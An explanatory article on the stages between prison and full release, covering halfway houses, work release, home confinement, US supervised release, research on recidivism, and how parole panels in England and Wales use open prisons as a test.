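# Halfway houses, work release and other stages between prison and full release

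## The stages between prison and full release

Many prison systems move people through one or more intermediate stages, each with more liberty than ordinary prison and less than full release. These can be an open prison, a day job outside, a supervised house, home confinement, or a period under a parole or probation officer. In the United States, about 12,000 people, or 8 percent of those in the custody of the Federal Bureau of Prisons, lived in a halfway house or under home confinement on May 1, 2025, according to *Bureau of Prisons* (2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO. People who study or run these stages describe their role differently. One account is that they help people settle, and another is that they test who will use a little freedom well before officials grant more. Critics say they extend official control over people who would otherwise be free of it.

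Charities ran the earliest halfway houses. Carter and McLean, in a criminal justice textbook, trace them to England and Ireland in the early 1800s and to Massachusetts around 1820. Wisconsin's Huber Law of 1913 brought day release for work into American law. It allowed people serving short sentences in county jails to keep a job outside and return at night. In the 1950s churches and charities opened a new wave of houses, among them St. Leonard's House in Chicago and Dismas House in St. Louis. According to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Residential Reentry Centers Reference Guide* (2020), the Bureau of Prisons then set up Pre-Release Guidance Centers for young prisoners and extended them to adults after the Prisoner Rehabilitation Act of 1965. NACDL and FAMM (2008), a defence lawyers' association and a sentencing reform group, add that the bureau used the expanded houses first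 for people who needed drug treatment and later for any prisoner it thought it could manage safely outside. In 1981, short of staff, the bureau closed the houses it ran itself and has relied on contractors since.

### What distinguishes one stage from another

The names of these stages vary between countries and even between American states, so it helps to ask where the person sleeps, what they may do during the day, who decides, and what sends them back.

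| Stage | Nights | Days | Who decides | What sends the person back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open prison | A prison with few physical barriers | Work, study, sometimes a job outside | The prison service | Leaving without permission; serious misconduct |
| Temporary release (furlough, temporary licence) | Prison, except on overnight leave | An approved visit lasting hours or days | Usually the head of the prison | The leave simply ends; a late return or broken condition brings punishment |
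| Work release | A prison or supervised residence | An outside job | The prison service or a parole board | Absence from the assigned place; serious or repeated rule-breaking |
| Semi-liberty (France) | Custody | Work or treatment outside | A judge | Breaking the timetable or other conditions |
| Halfway house | A supervised residence | Work, job-seeking, treatment, approved visits | The prison service or a court | Unauthorised absence, drug use, other breaches |
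| Home confinement | The person's own or a relative's home | Approved outings only, usually with an electronic monitor | The prison service or a court | Unapproved outings; other breaches |
| Parole | Usually home | Ordinary life under conditions | A parole board | A new crime or a technical violation |

A technical violation is a breach of a supervision rule, such as a missed appointment or a failed drug test, without a conviction for a new crime. Revocation means removing someone from the stage, usually by returning them to prison.

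Federal furloughs are short and tightly restricted. *Community Programs*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, lets a warden release a prisoner without an escort for up to 30 days, for instance to see a family in crisis, prepare for release or get medical treatment. A day furlough lasts at most 16 hours and must end before midnight. Wardens ordinarily refuse anyone who has been convicted of a serious crime against a person or has had a furlough in the past 90 days. While out, the prisoner may not drive, marry or sign a contract without written permission, and he may not bring back anything he did not take with him. The statute behind these rules, in the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, requires "reasonable cause to believe that a prisoner will honor the trust".

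The same statute lets federal prisoners hold paid jobs outside while they remain in official detention. They must be paid at least the local wage for similar work and must agree to contribute to the cost of their detention. States divide responsibility for work release differently. In Iowa, the parole board approves people for it, and district corrections departments house and supervise them. The Iowa Administrative Code's *Work Release* chapter sorts violations into technical, minor and major, each with its own range of sanctions. For a serious violation, the district asks the state corrections department to consider a transfer to a secure institution. A resident who is absent from where he is required to be may also have committed a felony, and he owes the officers' wages and mileage if they have to bring him back. In exceptional cases, Iowa allows "home work release", in which the person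 lives at home. This closely resembles home confinement, which is one reason to classify these stages by the four questions rather than by name.

The closest American equivalent to an open prison is the federal minimum-security camp. In May 2026, the Bureau of Prisons began using these camps more widely as a step before the halfway house (Correctional News, *BOP Expands Minimum-Security Camp Use for Reentry*, 2026).

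### Halfway out and halfway in

The National Institute of Corrections, a US government agency, applies the term "halfway house" to homes for people leaving prison, drug rehabilitation or mental health treatment. Within criminal justice, Carter and McLean describe some houses that offer little beyond a bed and others that run several kinds of treatment and hold up to 500 people.

The more important distinction is between houses for people leaving prison and houses that courts use as an alternative to prison. *Halfway house programmes* (2022), the College of Policing's summary of research for police in England and Wales, calls these "halfway-out" and "halfway-in" houses. US federal courts and prison officials use the same contracted houses for both purposes. A judge can order someone to live in one while awaiting trial, as a condition of probation, or as a sanction for breaking the rules of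 supervision. The same house may therefore hold prisoners finishing long sentences, probationers who have never been to prison, and defendants who have not been convicted of anything.

A prisoner sent to a halfway house would otherwise have spent some months longer in prison or gone straight home. A probationer's alternative is harder to determine. Without the halfway house, the judge might have sent him to prison or let him stay at home under lighter supervision. The placement gives him more freedom in the first case and less in the second, and his file may not show which case applies.

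### One route through the federal system

An invented prisoner, Martin, can show how legal status changes along the way. He is serving ten years for a Class C felony, a middle grade of federal crime, and the judge has ordered three years of supervised release to follow. Under the U.S. Code's *Release of a prisoner* section he can earn up to 54 days of credit for good conduct for each year of his sentence, 540 days in all, so he can expect to finish his imprisonment after about eight and a half years. The bureau may place him in a halfway house for up to the last twelve months of that time. It may confine him at home for 10 percent of his term or six months, whichever is shorter, which for him means six months. (Credits for completing prison programmes, which Congress created in 2018, can lengthen both periods for some prisoners.)

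At the start Martin is in the custody of the bureau, which chooses where he lives. His sentencing judge may recommend a halfway house, but under the law on places of imprisonment, published on GovInfo, the recommendation does not bind the bureau and no court may review the bureau's choice. Some 17 to 19 months before his release date, his unit's staff recommend whether he should go to a halfway house and for how long. They weigh his offence, his history, any statement by the judge, sentencing policy and the house's resources. The warden must approve, a regional office handles the referral, and the contractor running the house can still turn him down, according to the Bureau of Prisons' *Residential Reentry Center* page. Prisoners sometimes hesitate too. 1619 Education describes a real prisoner, Tedder, who had to choose whether to spend his last ten months in the federal prison at Danbury,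 Connecticut, or in a halfway house. His case manager advised him to stay in prison, but he went to a 160-bed house in Brooklyn and had a construction job within weeks.

Martin may travel to the halfway house alone, on a furlough. He remains in the legal custody of the Attorney General during the trip, and prosecutors can charge him with escape if he never arrives.

At the halfway house he is still a federal prisoner. Staff count residents at fixed and random times through the day. He signs out for work, job interviews, counselling, visits or recreation, and staff may telephone or turn up wherever he has gone. They may test him for drugs and alcohol when he returns. The bureau normally expects him to be working 40 hours a week within 15 days of arrival, and he pays a quarter of his gross income towards his keep, up to the daily rate in the contract. If he breaks the rules, the bureau can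 return him to prison for the rest of his sentence. He can appeal against discipline through the bureau's internal complaints procedure, as he could in prison.

Staff generally consider residents for home confinement every two weeks. Martin qualifies once he has somewhere to live and has shown that he no longer needs the house's services and close supervision. He moves to his sister's flat and wears an electronic monitor, but the halfway house still supervises him. Under the standard contract GAO describes, he must come back to the house weekly, take drug and alcohol tests about as often as its residents do, and stay at home except for work and approved activities. Staff must visit his home and workplace at least monthly. He is still legally in the bureau's custody, and the bureau considers home confinement the least restrictive form of it.

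A 2018 federal law lets prisoners earn credits from programmes towards a move to a halfway house or home confinement. For prisoners placed this way, the Bureau of Prisons must, as far as practicable, relax the conditions as they continue to comply. If a prisoner commits a technical violation, the bureau may tighten the conditions or send the person back to prison. It must send the person back for any other violation.

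When Martin's imprisonment ends, his legal position changes more than his daily life. He begins supervised release, which the judge imposed at sentencing and a probation officer now oversees. Supervised release resembles parole, but it follows the prison term, whereas a parole board releases a person before the sentence ends. According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Supervised Release Toolkit*, supervised release replaced parole for federal crimes committed after November 1, 1987.

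The power to send Martin back to prison has also moved from the bureau to a court. Under the supervised release section of the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, a judge can revoke his release after finding it more likely than not that he broke a condition, a much lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. For a Class C felony, the judge can impose up to two years in prison for each revocation, with no credit for time already spent under supervision. The judge must revoke release for some breaches, such as possessing a gun, refusing drug tests or failing more than three of them in a year. If all goes well, the judge may end supervision early, after a year.

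A judge can also order a person on supervised release to live in a halfway house, and federal courts have disagreed about whether leaving such a house without permission counts as escape from custody. Willamette Law Online's *United States v. Burke* (2012) summarises the case of a man who was due to spend 180 days in a house in Spokane, Washington, but signed out and did not come back. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that he had not been in custody and so had not committed the crime of escape. In *United States of America v. Jamie Goad* (2015), the Eighth Circuit, which covers part of the Midwest, held the opposite about a man who had left an Iowa house. It reasoned that a court had ordered him to live there, and that he left even though the house barred departures without permission. Two other appeals courts had already taken the same view.

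### What researchers count, and what they compare

Recidivism means a return to crime or custody, and researchers usually measure it by rearrest, reconviction or reimprisonment. Rearrest counts the most events, but it includes arrests of innocent people and depends on where the police look. Reconviction requires proof, so it comes later and misses cases that prosecutors drop. Reimprisonment counts technical violations as well as new crimes, so it is a poor measure of crime for anyone under strict supervision. The three measures can give different results for the same programme. The College of Policing reports that researchers pooled nine studies of halfway houses in 2019. Five had data on arrest, four on conviction and five on imprisonment, and the result for conviction did not match the other two.

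The date from which researchers start counting new offences also matters. If they start when one group enters a halfway house while the other stays in prison, the halfway house group has more months in which to offend, because people in prison have little opportunity to commit crimes such as burglary.

Judging a stage also requires knowing what the person would have had without it, which may be more prison or direct release. Six months in a halfway house could easily be better than six more months in prison and worse than six months at home with an ordinary probation officer. The 2019 review compared people in halfway houses with people who went from prison to traditional probation supervision, so it bears on the choice between a halfway house and direct release but cannot settle whether a halfway house is better than staying in prison.

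Even with the right comparison, the two groups may differ from the start, a problem called selection bias. The rules of the federal system almost guarantee it, because officials choose people for home confinement partly for their low risk of reoffending and their family support. Suppose a halfway house has no effect on reoffending. Of 200 prisoners, 100 have a family to go home to, and 20 percent of them will reoffend. The other 100 have no family to go home to, and 50 percent of them will reoffend. Staff send 80 people with families and 20 without to the halfway house. Of these 100 residents, 16 plus 10 reoffend, or 26 percent. Of the 100 people who did not go, 4 plus 40 reoffend, or 44 percent. The house therefore appears to cut reoffending by 18 percentage points.

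The bias can also work against halfway houses. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts advises that halfway houses may suit higher-risk people best and suggests lighter measures for the rest. If judges follow that advice, they will send halfway houses people who were already more likely to fail, and a simple comparison will make the houses look harmful.

Random assignment deals with this most directly. A lottery decides who enters the stage, so the two groups will be alike on average in both recorded and unrecorded traits. Officials seldom agree to a lottery because it prevents them from choosing who takes part.

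More often, researchers use matching. They pair each person who went through the stage with someone who did not but who has the same age, offence, criminal record and other characteristics, then compare the pairs. In the example, matching on family ties would compare 20 percent with 20 percent and correctly find no effect. But if the files do not record family ties, researchers cannot match on them, and the false difference remains.

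An instrumental variable is something outside the person's control that changes the chance of getting the stage and affects reoffending in no other way. Suppose a prison assigns people to case managers at random. Generous managers send 60 of every 100 to a halfway house, and strict ones send 40. Later, 30 of every 100 people with generous managers reoffend, against 32 with strict ones. Only 20 people in each 100 had a different placement because of their manager, so the whole two-point gap must come from them:

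(30 − 32) ÷ (60 − 40) = −0.10

The estimated fall of ten percentage points applies only to people whose placement depended on which manager they were assigned, not to those whom every manager would send to a halfway house or every manager would refuse. The estimate is also wrong if the managers who send more people to halfway houses help people in other ways, such as finding them somewhere to live, because it then includes the effect of that help.

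None of these methods corrects for how closely staff watch. Suppose two places each hold 100 people, and 30 in each break a rule. If staff catch 80 percent of breaches in one place and 20 percent in the other, they record 24 and 6, so the first place looks four times as bad even though conduct is the same. If the closely watched place improves behaviour, so that only 15 people there break the rule, its staff still record 12 breaches, twice as many as the other place, although half as many people broke the rule.

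Staff at a halfway house are likely to detect more violations than officers supervising people after release. Staff count residents daily and may test them for drugs whenever they return, while federal law requires as few as three drug tests during supervised release, and a court can waive them. Assigning people by lottery does not remove this difference, because those placed in the house are still watched more closely. A safer comparison counts events that staff at that stage do not record, such as arrests by local police for new crimes, over a period after the stage has ended, when both groups live under similar supervision.

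## The case that a gradual return helps people settle

Reformers and many prison services favour gradual release because a person who leaves prison in one step has to solve several problems within a few weeks. He may have no home, income or valid identity papers. Staff may have decided for years when he ate and slept, and his family may have got used to living without him. Each problem makes the others harder. An employer wants identification and an address, a landlord wants proof of income, and a parole officer expects him at appointments whether or not he can pay the bus fare. Gibbs, Stockings and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of supported accommodation on health and criminal justice outcomes*, note that unstable housing makes parole conditions harder to meet and revocation more likely.

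A gradual return lets people deal with these problems one at a time. If Martin goes to a halfway house, he has a bed on the first night. He can look for work from there, save some of his wages, and start looking for a flat once he has payslips to show a landlord. If he loses the job in the second month, he still has somewhere to sleep.

The *UN Standard Minimum Rules for the Treatment of Prisoners* (2015), known as the Nelson Mandela Rules, call a gradual return to society desirable. They suggest either a special regime before release or a trial release under supervision. The police must not run this supervision, and it should come with "effective social aid". In its handbook on reintegration, the UN Office on Drugs and Crime also argues that communities become unsafe when prisons release people without preparation, supervision or support.

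### The first weeks after release

The best evidence that this period is dangerous comes from death records. For *Rates and causes of death after release from incarceration*, Borschmann and Kinner worked with research teams in eight countries to combine records on 1.47 million people who left prison or jail between 1980 and 2018. In the first week after release, people died at a rate of 1,612 per 100,000 person-years. At that rate, about 16 in every 1,000 people would die over a full year. Among people who had been out for more than a year, the rate was 737, less than half that. The teams left out the day of release itself because some records seemed to count deaths in custody as deaths on the day of release.

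Poisoning by alcohol or other drugs accounted for about two-fifths of the first-week death rate, and suicide was the next largest cause the researchers reported. According to the University of Oxford, overdose was the leading cause of death in the first few weeks in every country except Brazil. People lose tolerance for heroin in prison, so a dose they once survived can kill them after release. *Meta-analysis of drug-related deaths soon after release from prison* pools six studies that followed people for at least twelve weeks. In those studies, drug-related deaths were about three to eight times as frequent in the first two weeks as in the following ten. The ratio was 7.5 in the United Kingdom and 3.1 in New Mexico.

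These deaths are a strong reason to help people as they leave prison, but it is less clear that an intermediate stage would prevent them. A halfway house does not restore lost tolerance, so a resident who stays off heroin for six months may be just as vulnerable when he leaves. Unless he gets treatment in the meantime, the stage may only postpone the danger. Staff may be close enough to respond to an overdose, but a resident who fears being sent back to prison has a reason to hide his drug use from them.

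The international figures do not clearly support gradual release either. The first-week death rate was highest in Europe, at 2,762, and lowest in the United States, at 934. The European records came from Norway, Scotland and Sweden, and Norway's prison service makes gradual release a principle. Drug use and record-keeping differ too much between countries for these figures to count as evidence against gradual release, but a policy of gradual release does not remove the risk of death soon after release.

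People in a freer stage of custody are not necessarily safer. *All-cause and cause-specific mortality during and following incarceration in Brazil* follows 114,751 people in the state of Mato Grosso do Sul. Among men and boys in custody, the excess of deaths was largest in semi-open prisons, where they died at 2.4 times the rate of people who had not been incarcerated. Across all the prisons, the excess came from violence, suicide and infectious disease. Semi-open prisons may hold people who were already in more danger, so the comparison does not prove that the prisons caused the deaths.

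### What a stage can provide

The simplest benefit of a halfway house is a bed at a fixed address, which helps a person receive post, keep appointments and sleep before a shift.

Under the Mandela Rules, prisons should set aside part of each prisoner's earnings as savings for release, and an outside job should let those savings grow faster than prison work does. But halfway-house charges can offset some of this gain. Martin's charge, a quarter of gross income, would take $3,000 over 20 weeks from a wage of $600 a week. That money might have covered a deposit and the first month's rent on a flat.

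A stage between prison and full release provides time to arrange documents and treatment. Under the Mandela Rules, agencies that help released prisoners should make sure these people have identity papers, suitable clothing, a home and work to go to, and enough money for the first days. The agencies should be able to meet prisoners from the start of the sentence. For medical treatment, the aim is to avoid a gap in care when someone moves from the prison doctor to the next one.

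However, access to services may not be enough to change behaviour. *Medicaid Expansion's Spillover to the Criminal Justice System* describes two American programmes that GAO examined. In Florida, people released with access to community services, including public health insurance, were no less likely overall to be rearrested. The state's insurance did not cover addiction treatment at the time, which may explain the result. In Michigan, health workers met prisoners before release and connected them with services outside. Recidivism fell by 18 percentage points among people on two-year parole, but there was no control group, so something else may have caused the fall.

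Family contact can provide a home, a lift to work or news of a job. Mathlin, Freestone and Jones (2022), in *Factors associated with successful reintegration for male offenders*, reviewed 34 studies and included prison visits among six factors linked to how men fared after release. Selection bias may explain part of the link, since men with close families are likely to get more visits. Unlike visits, temporary release lets a father spend a weekend at home, where he can learn how the household now runs and his family can find out whether they want him back.

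Finally, a gradual return gives people practice at ordinary decisions. Someone in a closed prison rarely has to choose between paying a bill and buying shoes, or get himself to work on time. On work release he can do both while the consequences of a mistake are still small, provided that staff discuss a missed bus with him rather than send him back to prison for it.

### Normality in Norwegian prisons

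Norway tries to narrow the gap between prison and freedom. Under the Norwegian Correctional Service's principle of normality, life in prison should resemble life outside as far as security and resources allow. The punishment is the loss of liberty, so prisoners keep their other rights. In Justice Trends' *Marianne Vollan*, the service's director general describes prisoners as citizens who can still vote and use public services such as health care and schools. Prisoners do not have to earn their rights, and staff need a reason to withhold any of them.

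Under this principle, local public services send doctors, teachers and librarians into the prisons, so prisoners can meet people from the services they will use after release. Under the same principle, unless security requires otherwise, the prison service moves prisoners from high-security to lower-security prisons, then to halfway houses, and finally lets them serve the rest of their sentences outside. It argues that the more institutional a system is, the harder people find it to return to freedom.

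Normality is broader than staged release because it applies from the first day in a closed prison. If a prisoner already manages his own money and sees a doctor from the local health service, release changes fewer things at once. Norway adopted its current approach fairly recently. *Normality behind the Walls*, an article about Halden Prison, traces it to a response to serious problems in the country's prisons in the 1980s and 1990s.

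Supporters often point to Norway's low recidivism. Heidi Bottolfs, a senior official in the country's Directorate of Corrections, gives rates of 22.9 percent for men and 13.4 percent for women who left prison between 2015 and 2018. Researchers counted new offending up to September 2020, so they followed some people for less than two years and others for more than five. Norway's prison population is also unusual. The average sentence is about eight months, and more than 60 percent of sentences last three months or less. Many of these people may already have had a low risk of reoffending, and there was little time to move them through several stages. Almost 70 percent of Norway's prison places are high-security. The recidivism rates are consistent with the benefits supporters claim, but they don't show how much is due to normality rather than to short sentences, public services or the kinds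 of people Norway imprisons.

### Whether help reduces crime

If a gradual return works mainly by helping people with homes, jobs and treatment, programmes that provide this help should reduce reoffending. Randomised trials are a fair way to test that. Berghuis (2018), in *Reentry Programs for Adult Male Offender Recidivism and Reintegration*, searched more than 8,000 titles and found nine such trials, all of programmes for men in the United States. Two tested work release, and the others tested help such as temporary jobs, vocational counselling, housing or mentoring.

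She pooled the trials that measured rearrest and calculated an odds ratio of 0.89, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 1.07. Odds are the number of people rearrested divided by the number who are not. If half the comparison group were rearrested, a ratio of 0.89 would mean that 47 percent of the programme group would be too. The interval would run from about 43 to 52 percent, so the trials are compatible with a useful reduction, no effect or a slight increase. The results for reconviction (0.93) and reimprisonment (0.90) were also too uncertain to show a benefit.

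The trials had weaknesses that could have hidden a benefit. Only four of the nine checked whether staff had delivered the programme as planned, and those checks found uneven services, poor communication between agencies and few participants using the services. Two trials did not assign everyone at random. In one Minnesota programme, participants were more likely to find work and avoid homelessness, but they also moved house more often. The trials are therefore better evidence of what these programmes achieved in practice than of what steady housing and work could do.

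MDRC, an American research organisation, ran two of the largest tests of whether a job helps former prisoners. It randomly assigned them to either a temporary paid job with further support or basic help looking for work. One trial took place in New York and the other in Chicago, Detroit, Milwaukee and Minneapolis–St. Paul. Berghuis's nine already include the four-city trial, so only the New York trial adds a separate result to hers.

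| | New York | Four Midwestern cities |
|---|---|---|
| People compared | 385 recently released | 1,813 recently released men |
| Follow-up | Three years | Two years |
| Arrested: job group | 49% | 55% |
| Arrested: comparison group | 59% | 52% |
| Lasting gain in ordinary jobs | Small and inconsistent | None |

In both trials, employment rose sharply while the temporary jobs lasted, then fell back as people left them. The New York job group had fewer arrests, convictions and returns to custody, but the small differences in arrests and convictions in the Midwest could easily have been due to chance. Employment alone cannot explain the New York result. Participants there worked in crews of about six under a supervisor from the programme, and they were more likely than the comparison group to say they had someone to turn to for advice. The Midwestern comparison groups also got better help with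 finding work, which would have narrowed any difference. The New York figures cover only the recently released participants, a subset of the 977 people in that trial, so the result needs to be replicated before it is used to set policy.

Studies of housing have been less rigorous. Gibbs and colleagues reviewed 28 studies of supported accommodation, which combines a temporary home with services such as counselling or training. Only nine had a comparison group, and none of the studies of crime assigned people at random. Four of the five that measured reimprisonment reported some improvement. In all three that measured parole revocation, residents lasted longer before losing their parole. But only one of four found fewer rearrests, and one of three found fewer reconvictions. The reviewers had low certainty in these findings. They raise closer supervision of residents as a possible bias, but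 it would make the houses look less effective, so it cannot explain why fewer residents returned to prison.

Research on treatment also shows fewer returns to prison but little change in arrests. *Are Non-Pharmacological Interventions Effective in Reducing Drug Use and Criminality?* pooled 21 studies of drug-using offenders and found almost no difference in arrests. The risk of reimprisonment was 30 percent lower in the eight studies that measured it. *Interventions for drug-using offenders with co-occurring mental health problems* covers a trial of a therapeutic community, a residence where people work on their recovery together. About half as many people returned to prison from the therapeutic community as from a group under parole supervision with case management. Two other trials of therapeutic communities found no reduction in rearrest.

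Help may keep people out of prison without changing how often they commit crimes. In MDRC's four-city trial, 31 percent of participants went back to prison for technical violations, which are breaches of supervision rules, and only about 13 percent for new crimes. A person with a stable address and a caseworker can keep appointments more easily, and an officer may be more willing to give him another chance. Staying out of prison still matters to him and his family, but it does not show that the public is safer.

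Studies with weaker methods often report more encouraging results. *Criminal Justice Involvement after Release from Prison* describes a programme that offered women with HIV mental health care and help with housing and money. Seventeen percent of participants returned to prison, against 41 percent of other women, but the women were not assigned at random. Berghuis cites early results from a review of women's programmes. The non-randomised studies showed a large benefit, with an odds ratio of 0.59, while the randomised trials showed no significant effect, a difference that selection bias could produce.

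Some programmes may still work better than average. CrimeSolutions' *adult reentry programs*, a US Justice Department profile, reports a 2014 analysis whose results favoured programmes that began in prison, continued after release, lasted at least 13 weeks and took high-risk people. This fits the case for a gradual return, since it favours continuous help over one-off help. But researchers who compare long programmes with short ones cannot be sure that length made the difference, because the long ones may also have had better staff or more money.

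### Help without confinement

None of the benefits described so far obviously requires custody. A charity can rent someone a room and an employer can pay him without a prison monitoring him. MDRC's participants took temporary jobs while living in the community. An earlier American experiment, the National Supported Work Demonstration of 1975 to 1980, had gradual stages without partial imprisonment. Supervisors were meant to raise their expectations step by step until the work resembled an ordinary job. The programme did not reduce recidivism overall among about 2,300 former prisoners, although participants over 26 did better.

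Housing can work in the same way. Gibbs and colleagues include a Washington State programme that housed high-risk people after prison. Its participants had fewer new convictions and parole revocations than a matched group, although the results for homelessness were mixed. If housing and support can achieve this, a prison service needs a separate reason to add curfews, searches and the threat of return to prison.

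Defenders of custody reply that the people who most need help may turn it down. Someone with an addiction may walk out of a voluntary hostel after one bad day, whereas a halfway-house resident knows that leaving could send him back to prison. The low take-up in Berghuis's trials partly supports this reply. But take-up also depends on the offer, and many people accepted when MDRC's programmes offered paid work straight away. Those people had volunteered for the trials, so we cannot infer how many reluctant prisoners would do the same. A parole officer can also require someone to attend treatment while he lives at home, which puts pressure on him to accept help without keeping him in custody longer.

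To find out whether confinement itself helps, researchers would need to give two groups the same housing, work and treatment and confine only one of them. None of the trials described here did this.

Even without that experiment, the case for custody weakens once a prison term has ended. Martin may not have the option of a flat of his own before then. Afterwards he could have the flat and the same help without living in custody, so a judge who orders him into a halfway house needs some reason beyond his need for somewhere to live.

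## The case that partial freedom tests whether more is safe

Another reason to keep someone in partial custody is that officials don't know whether he is safe to release. Good conduct under the routine of a closed prison may be a poor guide to what he will do with wages, free evenings and a home of his own. Officials could learn more by granting him a little freedom and watching how he uses it before deciding whether to grant more.

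Imagine a prisoner, Owen, who twice attacked a partner after drinking. He has spent six quiet years in a closed prison, with no partner living with him and little chance to drink. He may have learned to control his temper, or he may not have faced anything that provokes it. If he starts spending weekends at his brother's house, staff may begin to find out which is true.

Conduct in a closed prison provides some evidence of how a person will behave after release. A man who threatens officers whenever they refuse a request may well threaten a landlord. But other misconduct may be a response to prison itself. The Parole Board's *Imprisonment for Public Protection Member Guidance* (2026) warns panels that conduct in custody "might on occasion only reflect the custodial experience". This is a cautious claim, and the board cites no research for it. Still, the argument for testing people in partial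 freedom requires only that their conduct in a closed prison leaves important questions open and that their conduct in a freer setting can answer some of them.

### Testing people and rewarding them

Stages can also work as incentives. If prisoners know that good conduct leads to an open prison and then to weekends at home, they have a reason to behave well now. The programme credits in the US federal system work on this principle.

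An incentive can succeed even if officials learn nothing from it. For example, offering a move to an open prison to everyone who goes a year without a fight could reduce fights, even if a year without fights doesn't help predict who will offend after release.

Partial freedom given as a reward should go to whoever has behaved best, but as a test it is most useful when there is real doubt about whether someone can safely be given more. A large reward can also make the test unreliable, because the more Owen stands to gain from a clean record, the stronger his reason to behave well until the panel meets, whatever he means to do afterwards.

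### How parole panels use open prisons

The Parole Board for England and Wales uses open prisons as a test mainly for prisoners with no fixed release date. Some are serving life sentences, and others are serving imprisonment for public protection (IPP), which courts could impose between 2005 and 2012 on people they thought posed a significant risk of serious harm. Parliament abolished IPP for new cases but left existing sentences in force. Once a prisoner serving either sentence has completed his minimum term, a panel of the board decides whether to release him. The board says the panel must be satisfied that he no longer needs to be confined to protect the public, and that there is "no more than a minimal risk" of a further offence causing serious harm.

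A Parole Board panel that is not ready to release someone may recommend a move to an open prison if the justice secretary has asked for its advice. The minister must follow a decision to release, subject to legal challenge, but can reject a recommendation for an open prison, so the board does not decide who is tested there. Since January 2026 the minister has not sought the board's advice on open prisons for people with no fixed release date who are in Category A, the highest security category, or have Restricted Status.

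The board used to make a stronger case for testing than it does now. In a policy document, the Parole Board (2014) called open conditions "the only true testing ground". It reasoned that a prisoner might say all the right things on a course but could not show that he could fend for himself while others made every decision for him. In most cases, panels could not be satisfied about risk until he had successfully completed a period of testing, and release straight from a closed prison would be unusual. If an earlier test had ended too soon, panels would normally recommend that he return to an open prison to complete it.

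For about a year, prisoners could move to an open prison only if the time there was essential both to inform later release decisions and to prepare them for possible release. Dominic Raab, then justice secretary, introduced this criterion in June 2022. *How three words have turned parole on its head*, published by the Prison Reform Trust, a charity, reproduces the Parole Board's advice that it was no longer enough for a move to be beneficial. The trust welcomed the criterion's removal in 2023 in *Open conditions a welcome reversal but more clarification needed*.

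Under the directions of August 2023, which still apply, a panel must find that the prisoner has made enough progress in reducing his risk and is unlikely to abscond. For the minister to accept the recommendation, there must also be a "wholly persuasive case" for the move, according to a court judgment published by the National Archives. The Parole Board's *Types of Cases Guidance* (2023), since replaced, suggested that panels might make this case by citing the need to test "residual risk", the danger that may remain after a prisoner completes treatment.

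Open prisons test people largely through temporary release. Under the 2023 guidance, overnight release should follow a period of successful day release, and a prisoner should have no more than one overnight release in any 28 days. Prison governors decide how long each release lasts. Panels may later have to judge how much they can learn from these releases.

According to an earlier edition of the Parole Board's *Decision Making Framework Guidance*, panels consider whether the prisoner has used the skills he learned during his sentence and how he has responded to setbacks, including situations that could trigger risky behaviour. They look for conduct that resembles his past offending in action or motive. They also consider whether he follows rules, is open with others and works well with professionals. Under the Board's *Decision-Making Framework (January 2025 v2.0)* (2025), panels can take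 into account anything else relevant and must use their own judgement.

Suppose Owen misses a train on day release, calls the prison and gets back an hour late. On another day he returns on time but hides a new relationship from staff. The late return breaks a rule, but it has little bearing on whether he will attack a partner. The hidden relationship is more worrying, because his victims were partners and staff cannot help him manage a danger they do not know about. The Parole Board's *Decision Writing Guidance* requires panels to make this kind of distinction by deciding first whether evidence is relevant and then how much weight to give it.

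A return to closed prison does not automatically count as failure either. The Parole Board now tells panels that, depending on the circumstances, a prisoner's failure to sustain good behaviour in an open prison may be part of the practice and testing that open prisons exist to provide. This matters for honesty as well as fairness, because if admitting any difficulty could add several years to Owen's time in prison, he has good reason to conceal the relationship.

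Some people in open prisons already have a release date. *Operational Guidance* (2025) describes a scheme that presumes certain men should move to Category D, the category for open prisons, up to 36 months before their conditional release date. The move may help them settle or give them a reason to behave, but their release does not depend on how a panel judges their time there.

### What passing and failing reveal

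A small calculation shows how much a panel can learn from a stage. Suppose 100 people enter an open prison. If freed, 80 would be safe, meaning they would commit no serious offence, and 20 would not. The panel does not know which people are in which group. Ninety percent of the safe people pass the stage, and so do 60 percent of the unsafe people.

| | Safe if freed | Unsafe if freed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
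| Pass | 72 | 12 | 84 |
| Fail | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Before the stage, each of these people has an 80 percent chance of being safe. Among those who pass, the chance rises to 72 ÷ 84, or about 86 percent. Among those who fail, it falls to 50 percent, so half of them would have been safe.

The size of each change depends on how much more often one group passes or fails than the other. At the start, the odds of being safe are 4 to 1. Safe people are 1.5 times as likely to pass as unsafe people (90 ÷ 60), so a pass raises the odds to 6 to 1, or 86 percent. Unsafe people are four times as likely to fail as safe people (40 ÷ 10), so a failure lowers the odds to 1 to 1. In this example, a failure is much stronger evidence than a pass, but half the people who fail are still safe.

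If the panel releases only those who pass, it frees 12 unsafe people instead of the 20 it would free by releasing everyone, but it also keeps 8 safe people in custody. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm the unsafe people would do and how long the safe people kept in custody must wait for another chance.

The result may not change the decision. A panel that required an 85 percent chance that a person was safe would refuse release before the stage and grant it after a pass, but one that required 95 percent would refuse both times. For a single pass to raise the chance from 80 to 95 percent, with 90 percent of safe people still passing, the stage would have to fail about 81 percent of unsafe people. The legal test of "minimal risk" sets no percentage, but it is plainly demanding, and a modest improvement in the odds may not satisfy it.

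Careful selection for entry protects the public during the stage, but it makes the stage less informative as a test. The Parole Board tells panels to examine a transfer to an open prison as thoroughly as a release, because prisoners there may spend time outside without supervision. Suppose this scrutiny works well, and 95 of the 100 people who enter are already safe. With the same pass rates, about 86 safe people and 3 unsafe people pass, which raises the chance of being safe from 95 to about 97 percent. Of the 11 or 12 who fail, more than four-fifths would have been safe, a larger share of false alarms than with less careful selection.

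A high completion rate is also weak evidence that a stage works as a test. If 99 percent of people return on time from temporary release, or finish day parole in Canada without incident, most of them may have been safe from the start, or the stage may have been so easy that almost anyone would pass.

### What makes a stage informative

A panel learns something from a stage only if safe and unsafe people pass it at different rates. That is more likely if the stage resembles full freedom in the ways that matter for the particular person. For Owen, what matters is alcohol and close relationships. For a man who stole to pay gambling debts, it is money and a phone. A remote open prison where a van takes residents to a farm job and back would test neither well, and both would probably pass.

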